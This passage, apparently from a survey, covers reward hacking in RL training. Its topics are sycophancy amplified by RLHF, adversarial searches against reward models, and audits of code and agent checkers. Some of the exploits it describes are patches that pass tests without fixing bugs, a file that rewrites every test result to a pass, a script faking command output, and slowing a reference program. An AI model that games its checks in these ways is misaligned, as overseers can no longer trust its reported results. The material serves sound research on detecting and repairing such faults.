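Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained drawer policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each reward and 120 for the initial policy. The wrong drawer opened in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The 95% interval for the 14-point difference between the two rewards is wide, at about 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero. Training on either reward also raised the success rate. On videos of the initial policy's real trials, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures a mean reward of 0.59, against 0.10 overall, so the check would also have flagged Robometer using real footage.

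The rule also suggests that a repair must lower the score a rollout earns by moving the wrong object. In simulation, this takes no human labels. After each rollout, the researchers restored the simulator's saved state, returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place, and rendered the eight frames again. A rollout that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. Robometer then scored the altered frames.

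On the initial policy's rollouts, the mean reward for wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measure. On the real robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%. In the cube arrangement that Robometer had made much worse, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

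Two controls help explain why moving the objects back and re-rendering the frames worked. Re-rendering alone left the problem in place, so the reset was responsible. Setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm failed, and success fell from 88 cases to 25, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore its state and a clear list of the objects an instruction names. It also hides any real damage the robot does to the rest of the scene. A policy that opened the right drawer but knocked over a vase would get a full score, because the simulator would put the vase back before scoring.

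### The same condition in chatbots

Language models have a similar failure in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition that Luo and colleagues later applied to robots. For a prompt that contains a mistake, a response either agrees with it or does not. If the initial policy agrees with probability $p_0$, the exponential tilt changes that probability by

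$$p_\beta - p_0 = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{r/\beta}$ of agreeing and correcting responses. Under weak optimisation, agreement grows if agreeing responses have the higher mean reward. The factor $p_0(1-p_0)$ is 0.25 for a policy that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time, so a policy that already answers firmly has less to lose.

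Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in rewards to the people who compare responses. The difference depends on the average log-odds that a judge prefers agreement to correction, which can differ from the majority preference. Suppose judges prefer agreement 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding. Agreement wins most comparisons, but the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. This derivation assumes unlimited data and judges whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one.

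To measure the difference, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then applied best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with $n$ on those prompts and fell on the others. An average over all prompts could have hidden this, since the correcting responses scored higher on most of them. One weakness of the test is that the condition strictly concerns responses the initial policy would write unprompted, and these may differ from the responses of a model instructed to agree or correct.

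OpenAI had this problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

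The tests before launch had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the favourable numbers and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. This resembles the drawer case, where the success rate did not count wrong drawers. The OpenAI case is not evidence for the tilt rule, because the company published no reward scores for sycophantic and other responses. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process.

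### What the check can miss

The check requires someone to name the class of failure in advance. In the robot case, the Robometer paper had already reported that RoboReward gave high scores to rollouts with the wrong object, so Luo and colleagues knew to look for that failure. If they had labelled rollouts only as successes and failures, the mean reward for failures would have been well below the mean for successes, and the reward would have passed. Classes that are too broad hide specific failures that score highly, as an overall AUROC does.

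The predictions are also more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size, because real training only approximates the tilt. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's drawer rollouts until the average reward matched what training had reached. For Robometer, this predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2, and they actually rose by 10.0 and 10.2. For the simulator's measure, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In the second layout, the reward was a classifier that the researchers had trained on labelled outcomes, and the predicted gain in success was 33 points, about twice the actual 16.

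Reweighting only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, so it cannot show new behaviour that training a network might create. It can also miss rare behaviour, however high its reward, because a few hundred rollouts may contain no example to score.

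## Searching for bad behaviour that scores highly

A few hundred sampled responses will usually miss a rare failure, even one that training would make common. Testers can look for such failures in advance by training or steering a model to produce bad outputs that score well. This gives them specific outputs to judge, whereas some other searches return a general description of a reward model's biases.

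### What counts as a find

A find is a pair of outputs that the tested reward ranks one way and a trusted judgement ranks the other way. For a prompt $x$ and two responses, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write this as

$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad\text{and}\quad G(x,y_1) < G(x,y_2).$$

$R$ is the reward being tested. $G$ is the trusted judgement, which can come from people, a strong language model or, in an artificial test, a gold reward model.

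Two similar responses can meet these conditions by chance. A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs the same way as the judge reverses the other 25%, and many of those are close calls. For artificial tests, Bukharin and colleagues therefore also require the response to score above the initial policy's average for that prompt on the tested reward, and more than 1.96 standard deviations below its average on the gold score. If gold scores follow a normal distribution, only the worst 2.5% of the initial policy's responses would meet the gold-score condition.

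Ordinary sampling rarely produces such a response, because most very bad responses also get low rewards. If the two scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, someone would have to judge about 3,000 responses, on average, to find one that meets the strict criterion.

Ordinary optimisation against the reward is also a weak way to search for bad behaviour, because a policy can raise its score by genuinely improving, and early in training it often does. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its responses met the strict criterion on only 1.3% of test prompts. Most were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting. An older attack on text classifiers, which swaps words for synonyms, met the basic criterion on 18.8% of test prompts and the strict one on none.

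### Adv-RM: a search with two reward models

The method that Bukharin and colleagues propose, Adv-RM, has four steps.

1. Take the target reward model and a second reward model, and put their scores on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. For each prompt, set a threshold $T(x)$ equal to the target's average score for the initial policy's responses.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a policy that scores highly on the target and low on the second model, with a heavy penalty for responses below the threshold.
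4. Keep the responses that pass the threshold and on which the models' disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the initial policy's responses.

The reward in the third step is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the target, $R_2$ is the second model and $C$ is a constant large enough to make the lower case always worse than the upper one. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. The invented example below uses $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and a threshold of 0.

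| Response | Target | Second model | Search reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 1.8 | −16.0 |
| Nonsense that the target overrates | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 |
| Nonsense that both models score low | −0.5 | −3.0 | −25.5 |

Without the threshold, the last response would earn 29.5, and the search would return mostly text that the target already scores correctly. The large weight also matters because, with $\lambda = 1$, a response that both models rate as good, with scores of 5 and 2, would earn more than the overrated nonsense. When Bukharin and colleagues removed one component at a time, the strict success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 73% without the final filter, to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

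In the artificial test, the target and the second model had 8 billion parameters each and differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and the final judgement. Adv-RM generated four responses to each test prompt and kept the one on which the two models disagreed most. All of the kept responses met the strict criterion, compared with 1.3% for plain overoptimisation.

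The researchers then attacked three large public reward models that were among the best on RewardBench. Real preferences have no gold score, so four human annotators and two language models judged the pairs by the basic criterion. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Plain overoptimisation, human judges |
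|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper's introduction gives success rates of over 80% for all three, but the human figure for the largest model is slightly below that. Each human figure is based on about 50 pairs. The tricks that worked on the targets may also have worked on the language models, which would explain why Llama 405B accepted so few of the finds against the 70-billion-parameter model.

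Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so a tester has to repeat the search for every new reward model.

Bukharin and colleagues also used the bad responses they found to repair reward models. They paired each one with an ordinary response that scored above average, labelled the ordinary response as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. Adding more made the results worse. After two rounds of searching and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. The best gold score rose only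 slightly, so the benefit was mostly that training could safely continue for longer. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

### When disagreement signals low quality

The search treats disagreement between two reward models as a sign of a bad response, though it is not one for ordinary responses. In the artificial test, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on the initial policy's responses and −0.70 on those that Adv-RM produced. The target's scores were similar in both sets, so they do not explain the difference.

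The search itself probably explains part of this. On ordinary responses, the two models disagree only slightly, and either one may score too high. Adv-RM looks only for responses that the target scores much higher than the second model does. Among those responses, more disagreement means a lower score from the second model, which is usually right about extreme cases. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising disagreement throughout ordinary training may mostly add noise, even though large disagreements are a good guide to faults.

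The second model may still be the one that errs, and the search cannot distinguish a good response that this model badly underrates from a bad response that the target overrates. In the human evaluation, about a fifth of the finds against the two Nemotron models did not count as successes, because the annotators either preferred the supposedly bad response or saw no clear difference. This is manageable for a test, since people need to check only a few dozen finds. It is more serious for the repair, which labels every find as the worse response without a human check and so may train some of the second model's mistakes into the reward model.

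Errors that both models share are harder to detect because they produce no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such errors can be common among reward models from the same pretraining run. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss them.

### Changing responses of known quality

A search doesn't need a second reward model if it starts from responses whose quality is already known. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method in which a well-behaved policy writes a response one token at a time. At each step, the policy proposes its most probable next tokens, and the search picks the one that gives the unfinished response the lowest reward, with some preference for more probable tokens to keep the text fluent. Because the policy might have chosen any of these tokens itself, the response should stay good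 while its score falls.

Pathmanathan and Huang search for bad responses with high scores by using a policy trained on preference data with reversed labels and picking the tokens that raise the reward most. They count it as a failure of the reward when a bad variant scores above the original chosen response or a good variant scores below the original rejected one.

A response steered towards a low reward may really become worse, so Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the variants were still good or bad as intended. On two datasets about helpful and harmless behaviour, REFORM found more wrongly scored good responses than random edits or prompts asking a language model to vary particular attributes. REFORM was about as successful as these simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores, which reward hacking exploits.

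Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) then added corrected examples to the training data, based on the 5% of pairs that the reward model had fitted best. In the version published at the ACL conference, they report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average. The tests padded responses or altered harmful words by repeating them, misspelling them or putting them in capitals. The repaired model did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

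An even simpler method is to alter existing test pairs in ways that should not change which response is better, so that the original labels still apply and no new judgements are needed. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs from RewardBench in 28 such ways. Some changes are natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one.

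All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy, and many fell below chance on some transformations. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, while incorrect ones put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Part of the original accuracy evidently came from recognising the box, so a policy trained on such a reward model could increase its reward by boxing a wrong answer.

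Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On a set of difficult chat questions, rewording then lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.6, and the improvement extended to transformations not used in training. The drop shrank partly because accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, but accuracy on the reworded questions also rose, from 54.1% to 57.7%.

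Fixed rewordings take little effort to run and repeat, so they are a good first test. But they are the same for every reward model and cannot adapt to the weaknesses of a particular one. Wu and colleagues expect learned attacks to do more damage.

### Looking inside the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with the Auditor, a classifier that reads the target's internal activations. The Auditor competes with the Hacker, a policy that earns reward for scoring highly on the target and for evading the Auditor, with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. The target stays fixed.

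The Auditor learns from responses that people preferred and from suspicious responses by the Hacker. A Hacker response is suspicious if it scores well above the preferred response and its activations lie in a different direction from the rejected response's than the preferred response's do. Such a response scores highly for reasons unlike those that made people prefer the preferred one.

The experiments covered sycophancy, overlong answers and programs that cheat their unit tests. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all of which had high rewards. The mean reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, too close to separate the two groups. The Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. The reward model's activations therefore contained information about the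 exploits that its score did not reflect.

They then multiplied the reward by a power of the Auditor's probability during ordinary training. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| | Sycophancy | Cheating on unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
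| Reward weighted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to errors that disagreement misses. Two reward models trained on the same data share its biases, so they tend to agree on a flattering answer even when it is wrong. But the two methods also differ in how they use the responses they find. When the researchers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses instead of using the Auditor, sycophancy was 43.1% and cheating 32.3%. So most of the advantage over Adv-RM comes from the Auditor's continuous checking, and a small part comes from the responses the Hacker finds.

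The Auditor is better at detecting the kinds of exploit it was trained on. When trained on cheating programs, it detected new ones with an AUROC of 0.84, but an Auditor trained on sycophancy scored only 0.58 on the same task. It also needs access to the reward model's activations, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. And if the preference data favour a fault, an exploit may have the same internal signature as a good response.

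### Searching checkers and training environments

Automatic checkers usually give only a pass or a fail, so testers look for wrong outputs that pass. These count as high-scoring bad behaviour because they earn more than any honest attempt that fails. Testers can often confirm that an output is wrong by running code, which is cheaper and more reliable than asking a judge.

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs to expose its bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies it to checkers for maths, programs and tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Each test runs the same outputs through both a checker with planted bugs and a stricter version of it. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. These rates show that fuzzing exposes the planted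 bugs, but they don't measure how common such bugs are.

The same paper also replayed cases on existing open-source tools. One maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A tool-call checker rejected all 80 wrong cases, but it had been unable to parse any of them. A tester should therefore count how many outputs a checker can parse as well as how many it rejects.

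For larger programming tasks, testers now use language models to look for wrong solutions that pass the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests for real software bugs without fixing the bugs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection. A patch counted only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the known correct fix when both ran on the same inputs. The model produced a qualifying patch for 11 of 49 tasks (22%). One patch applied special settings only when given the exact file names used in the test.

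The comparison with the correct fix was essential, because in three more tasks that had seemed exploitable, the attacker had only found the correct fix. When Rajan stopped showing part of the correct fix to a stronger attacker, 31% of that attacker's passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

An agent working at a command line has more ways to cheat, because it can alter the machine on which the checker runs. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had three leading models attack 1,968 such tasks without seeing the checkers, and found exploits in 323 (16%). In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Attacking models instead replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

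An October 2026 follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). For Terminal Bench 2.0, which both audits cover, the figure rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. Both papers report exactly 3,632 successful attacks, so the increase may come mainly from a different way of counting tasks that appear in several collections, rather than from a better search.

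A fault in shared infrastructure can expose an entire collection of tasks at once. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor that found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. On nine of the ten, its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The exploit for SWE-bench was a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass. Although these are benchmarks, developers also use such environments for training.

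All these attackers tried to pass without doing the work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) looked for a less obvious fault, in which the agent does the work but also changes something nobody asked for. Abrich hand-edited correct runs from two simulated office and app environments. The checkers caught every harmful omission and wrong value among 261 edited runs, but they passed six AppWorld runs that repeated an action, such as sending a colleague the same payment request twice. When WorkArena checked forms only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs that had filled in an extra field.

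The duplicate request earns the same reward as the correct run, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. A search for higher scores would therefore miss it. Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the counts show that these loopholes exist but not how often agents would trigger them.

Repairing a checker can make it reject correct work. Of the repair tests that a language model wrote for Rajan, 62% failed on the correct fix, so using them would have penalised good solutions. The hardening method of Zeng and colleagues guards against this by accepting a repair only if known good solutions still pass and a fresh agent can still solve the task. After this hardening, the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks fell from 70% to 12%, while its success rate on honest attempts fell only from 93% to 91%.

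### Faults that training may never reach

A search may find faults that ordinary training would never exploit, because it has a different goal. Suppose the initial policy omits all punctuation in one response out of a million. Under the exponential tilt, a score advantage of $13.8\beta$, or only 1.4 points when $\beta$ is 0.1, is enough to raise that share to a half. But if a training run samples 100,000 responses from the initial policy, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will lack punctuation. Training could still reach this behaviour gradually if dropping a little punctuation already raised the score, but this isn't guaranteed.

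Adv-RM's policy started from the same kind of model as ordinary training and found high-scoring bad responses by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can reach them, at least with the help of a second reward model that ordinary training lacks. Repairing the faults it found delayed reward hacking in later runs, which is stronger evidence that ordinary training reaches them too. Repairing faults that training never reaches should not have caused this delay, unless the extra data improved the reward model in some more general way.

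Rajan looked for the same fault in a public set of agent runs that developers had used to train a coding model. The set included each run because its patch had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result on an input described in the task. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, and the other differing patches to be harmless or unclear. One wrong patch recognised the test's random numbers and returned prepared answers. The tests had therefore rewarded real errors, including some that looked deliberate, though no person checked the language model's labels.

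Such errors do not always do much harm to the trained model. In Zhang's experiment with small models, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points but did little harm, and the models had already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training. Ordinary sampling was therefore enough to find the fault, and an adversarial search might have focused on exploits that these models never attempted.

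A developer can use this difference to decide what to fix first. Bad behaviours that resemble the initial policy's errors matter immediately. Stranger ones matter more in long runs, in training without a KL penalty and with more capable policies.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing may have been too weak. When Rajan replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and kept the same prompt and tests, the share of tasks where a wrong patch passed the tests rose from 22% to 58%. Across three runs, the stronger model succeeded at least once on 35 of the 49 tasks. Many of these patches differ from the correct fix only in unusual situations. When Rajan counted only patches that differ on inputs described in the task, the share still rose, from 8% to 22%.

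Access to the checker's code can matter as much as the attacker's ability. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to write fast code and was scored on the code's speed relative to a reference program. An attacker that could read the checker found that it could slow down the reference program instead, for an apparent speed-up of more than 90,000 times. In 49 attempts without access, no attacker found this exploit. On the hardened tasks of Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 12% of attacks without the code and 63% with it.

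Testers can estimate what share of faults a search finds by comparing several searches. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents write tests for competitive programming problems. The agents saw each problem and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the submissions under audit. On programs that the official tests had rejected, the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2% of the faulty ones, compared with 93.6% for the official tests when the researchers reran them.

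The official tests had already found those faults, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search was nearly complete. One agent's tests exposed 589 faulty programs among 20,375 that the official tests had accepted, while the five agents together exposed 906. The single agent therefore found at most 65% of the faulty programs, and probably less, because all five may have missed some.

Planting known faults is another way to estimate how often the search succeeds. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that found a confirmed defect in 27 of 82 tasks. As a control, the auditor also examined one checker written to be correct and another with a planted defect. Estimating a success rate would take a larger set of planted faults. If the search finds 18 out of 20, for example, a clean result on a new checker is reasonably strong evidence against faults of the same kind, but little evidence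 against other kinds.

No search before training can be complete, so some developers keep searching during the run. By then the policy under training is also searching for high scores, and it makes far more attempts than most audits can. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited 147 training environments every one to three days, looking for attempts to read the checker's files and for large groups of runs with exactly the same score, which can mean that a constant answer earns reward. It also reconstructed the work behind the three best-scoring runs in each environment to see what those runs actually did.

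## Explaining what a reward model rewards

A search can find a bad response with a high score without showing which of its properties raised the score. If the response is long, flattering and full of invented quotations, any of these could be responsible. Researchers have tried to find out by editing responses to see which attributes change the score, or by examining the reward model's network to see which internal computations produce it.

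Either kind of explanation detects misspecification only if someone judges the rewarded attribute undesirable. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers with numbered lists. This is a fault if the lists make the answers worse, and no analysis of the reward model can settle whether they do.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), an early study of learned rewards in control tasks, combined saliency maps with hand-made inputs. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input where a small change would alter the reward most. In a simple grid world, the maps suggested that a learned reward depended mainly on the picture after a move and hardly on the picture before it, which surprised the researchers. They used the maps only to form hypotheses, which they then tested with the hand-made inputs. This caution was sensible, because *Exploratory Not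 Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) had found that the explanations people drew from saliency maps for game-playing agents were often subjective and impossible to falsify.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The simplest way to measure the effect of an attribute is to compare the average score of responses that have it with the average score of those that don't. This can mislead badly. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the negative responses also contain more typos. A reward model that ignores sentiment but penalises typos would then appear to reward positive sentiment.

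Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem. The two responses in such a pair are as alike as possible except for one attribute, so a difference in score should be due to that attribute. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias strength towards an attribute $A$ as the average difference over many prompts and pairs:

$$B(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big].$$

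They also measure $J(A)$, the share of pairs in which a trusted judge prefers the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. The attribute is a bias if $B(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that the reward model rewards the attribute but the judge more often prefers the version without it.

The pairs usually come from a language model instructed to change only one attribute, but it often changes others too. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of responses and then reverse it back. The scores should have returned to their original distribution, but it had shifted, so the rewriting had altered something besides sentiment. GPT-4o also corrected typing errors nearly every time, whatever attribute it was supposed to change.

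Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For a response $y$ without the attribute, they compare the first rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, and leave the original out:

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is the response $y$ rewritten to have the attribute, and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,0)$ is a rewrite that removes it. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for text without typing errors and ignores sentiment. A negative review with errors scores 0. Rewriting it as a positive review also corrects the errors, so the rewrite scores 2. Comparing it with the original makes positive sentiment look worth 2 points. Rewriting the positive review as a negative one leaves the corrections in place, so the score stays at 2. The difference between the two rewrites is 0, which is the true effect of sentiment on this reward model.

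Reber and colleagues proved that this estimate is correct on average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward independently of the attribute. The first condition will sometimes fail. For example, adding caveats to an answer tends to lengthen it and removing them tends to shorten it, so even with a double rewrite, the estimated effect of caveats could include the effect of length.

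### Searching for biases in words

A tester still has to think of an attribute before measuring it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to come up with attributes and tested this approach on Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Their search doesn't require access to the reward model's internals.

1. Six open language models answer prompts on a narrow topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
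2. Another language model looks at the scored answers and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
3. A rewriting model adds each attribute to a sample of answers, which gives a value of $B$ and $J$ for each attribute.
4. The search keeps the attributes with the best combinations of high $B$ and low $J$, asks for variations on them, and tests again.

After several rounds, the researchers retested the remaining attributes on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies. They also removed duplicates and kept only attributes that people would find undesirable, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a strict statistical test for both the reward model and the judge. To pass, the effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. The final test matters because a search over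 hundreds of attributes will find some that look like biases by chance.

The strangest candidate was triple spacing between words, which came up for questions about politics. The search reached it indirectly, after a typing error in one sampled answer led the language model to propose spelling errors as an attribute.

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
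| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search that kept only attributes with a positive effect would have dropped this line of search before reaching triple spacing. These figures come from small batches during the search. In later checks on other topics, triple spacing raised the reward for most kinds of conversational prompt, but not all.

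A more worrying case involved questions about plausible events that never happened. The search found that the reward rose when an answer included a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. In one pair, the original answer said it could not provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they wrote a more general attribute themselves, the inclusion of specific false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase corresponds to a 93% chance that a judge would prefer the version with the false details, but the actual judge preferred it in 16% of pairs.

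To see what the search might miss, the researchers planted biases in a reward model. They picked three attributes that a simple program can detect, such as opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", and added a fixed bonus for each, plus random noise. The language model that makes the first proposals could still suggest the right attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the sampled answers were a fair mix of ones with and without the attribute. The exact rates are very uncertain because each setting had only ten trials. The test also covered only the first step of the search, and the planted attributes were ordinary. It suggests that the search would probably find a strong bias towards a common attribute, but gives little reason to think that it would find a bias towards a rare one.

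### How far to trust the pairs and the judge

To limit side effects, Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to make minimal edits. But they rewrote each answer only once, to add the attribute, and used the original as the other half of the pair. If all three rewriters also tidy the text slightly, their agreement does not remove the error, whereas double rewriting would. Tidying is unlikely to explain the effect of invented details, since 2.52 points is large and the judge strongly disfavored the result, but it could plausibly explain small effects for other attributes.

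The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the method can find only biases that the judge does not share. This matters because language models that act as judges have biases of their own. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for these automatically in a similar way. A larger model rewrote wrong answers to display some superficial quality, such as novelty, and the researchers kept the qualities that caused more misjudgements. Across seven open models, the average error rate on a set of questions with known answers rose by 6.9 percentage points. Larger models in the same family had fewer biases, which suggests that a leading model may be a less biased judge. But on a harder set that the researchers built from the same material, four of five powerful judges did no better than guessing.

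Some of the 17 candidates are also debatable. One is advising a user who believes a conspiracy theory to speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Some users would find this considerate and others insulting. A developer who disagrees with the judge about whether a candidate is a fault can still use its measured effect on the reward.

The sampled answers also show which candidate biases are already common, and so which ones training could most easily amplify. None of the answers had triple spaces, and 1.6% had an unsourced quotation from an official. But when users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, 33% of the answers told them that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism. Wang and colleagues accept that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

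### Explaining a single comparison

The search produces general statements about a reward model, but a developer may want to know why one particular response scored higher than another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a language model trained to answer this question. It reads a prompt and two responses and names behaviours that might account for the higher score, such as breaking a procedure into ordered steps.

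He and colleagues test each proposed behaviour in both directions. A rewriting model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. An explanation succeeds only if both changes occur. This is a good safeguard against side effects of rewriting. If rewriting always improved the text slightly, adding an irrelevant behaviour would raise the score, but so would removing it, and the explanation would fail.

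The explainer first learned to imitate explanations from GPT-4o. It was then trained with direct preference optimisation on pairs of explanation sets, one that passed the two-way test and one that did not. The table gives the share of explanations that passed on 300 new pairs of responses. The ranges cover explainers built on three language models, and the "preset list" column shows results for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

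| Reward model under study | Preset list | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, and the trained explainers did better than the much larger GPT-4o, but more than half of their explanations still failed. Edits that moved the score up or down at random would pass both halves of the test a quarter of the time. An explanation from this system is therefore a hypothesis to check on the pair it explains. The same caution applies to GPT-4o, whose explanations succeeded only 35% to 38% of the time but would have read just as plausibly without testing.

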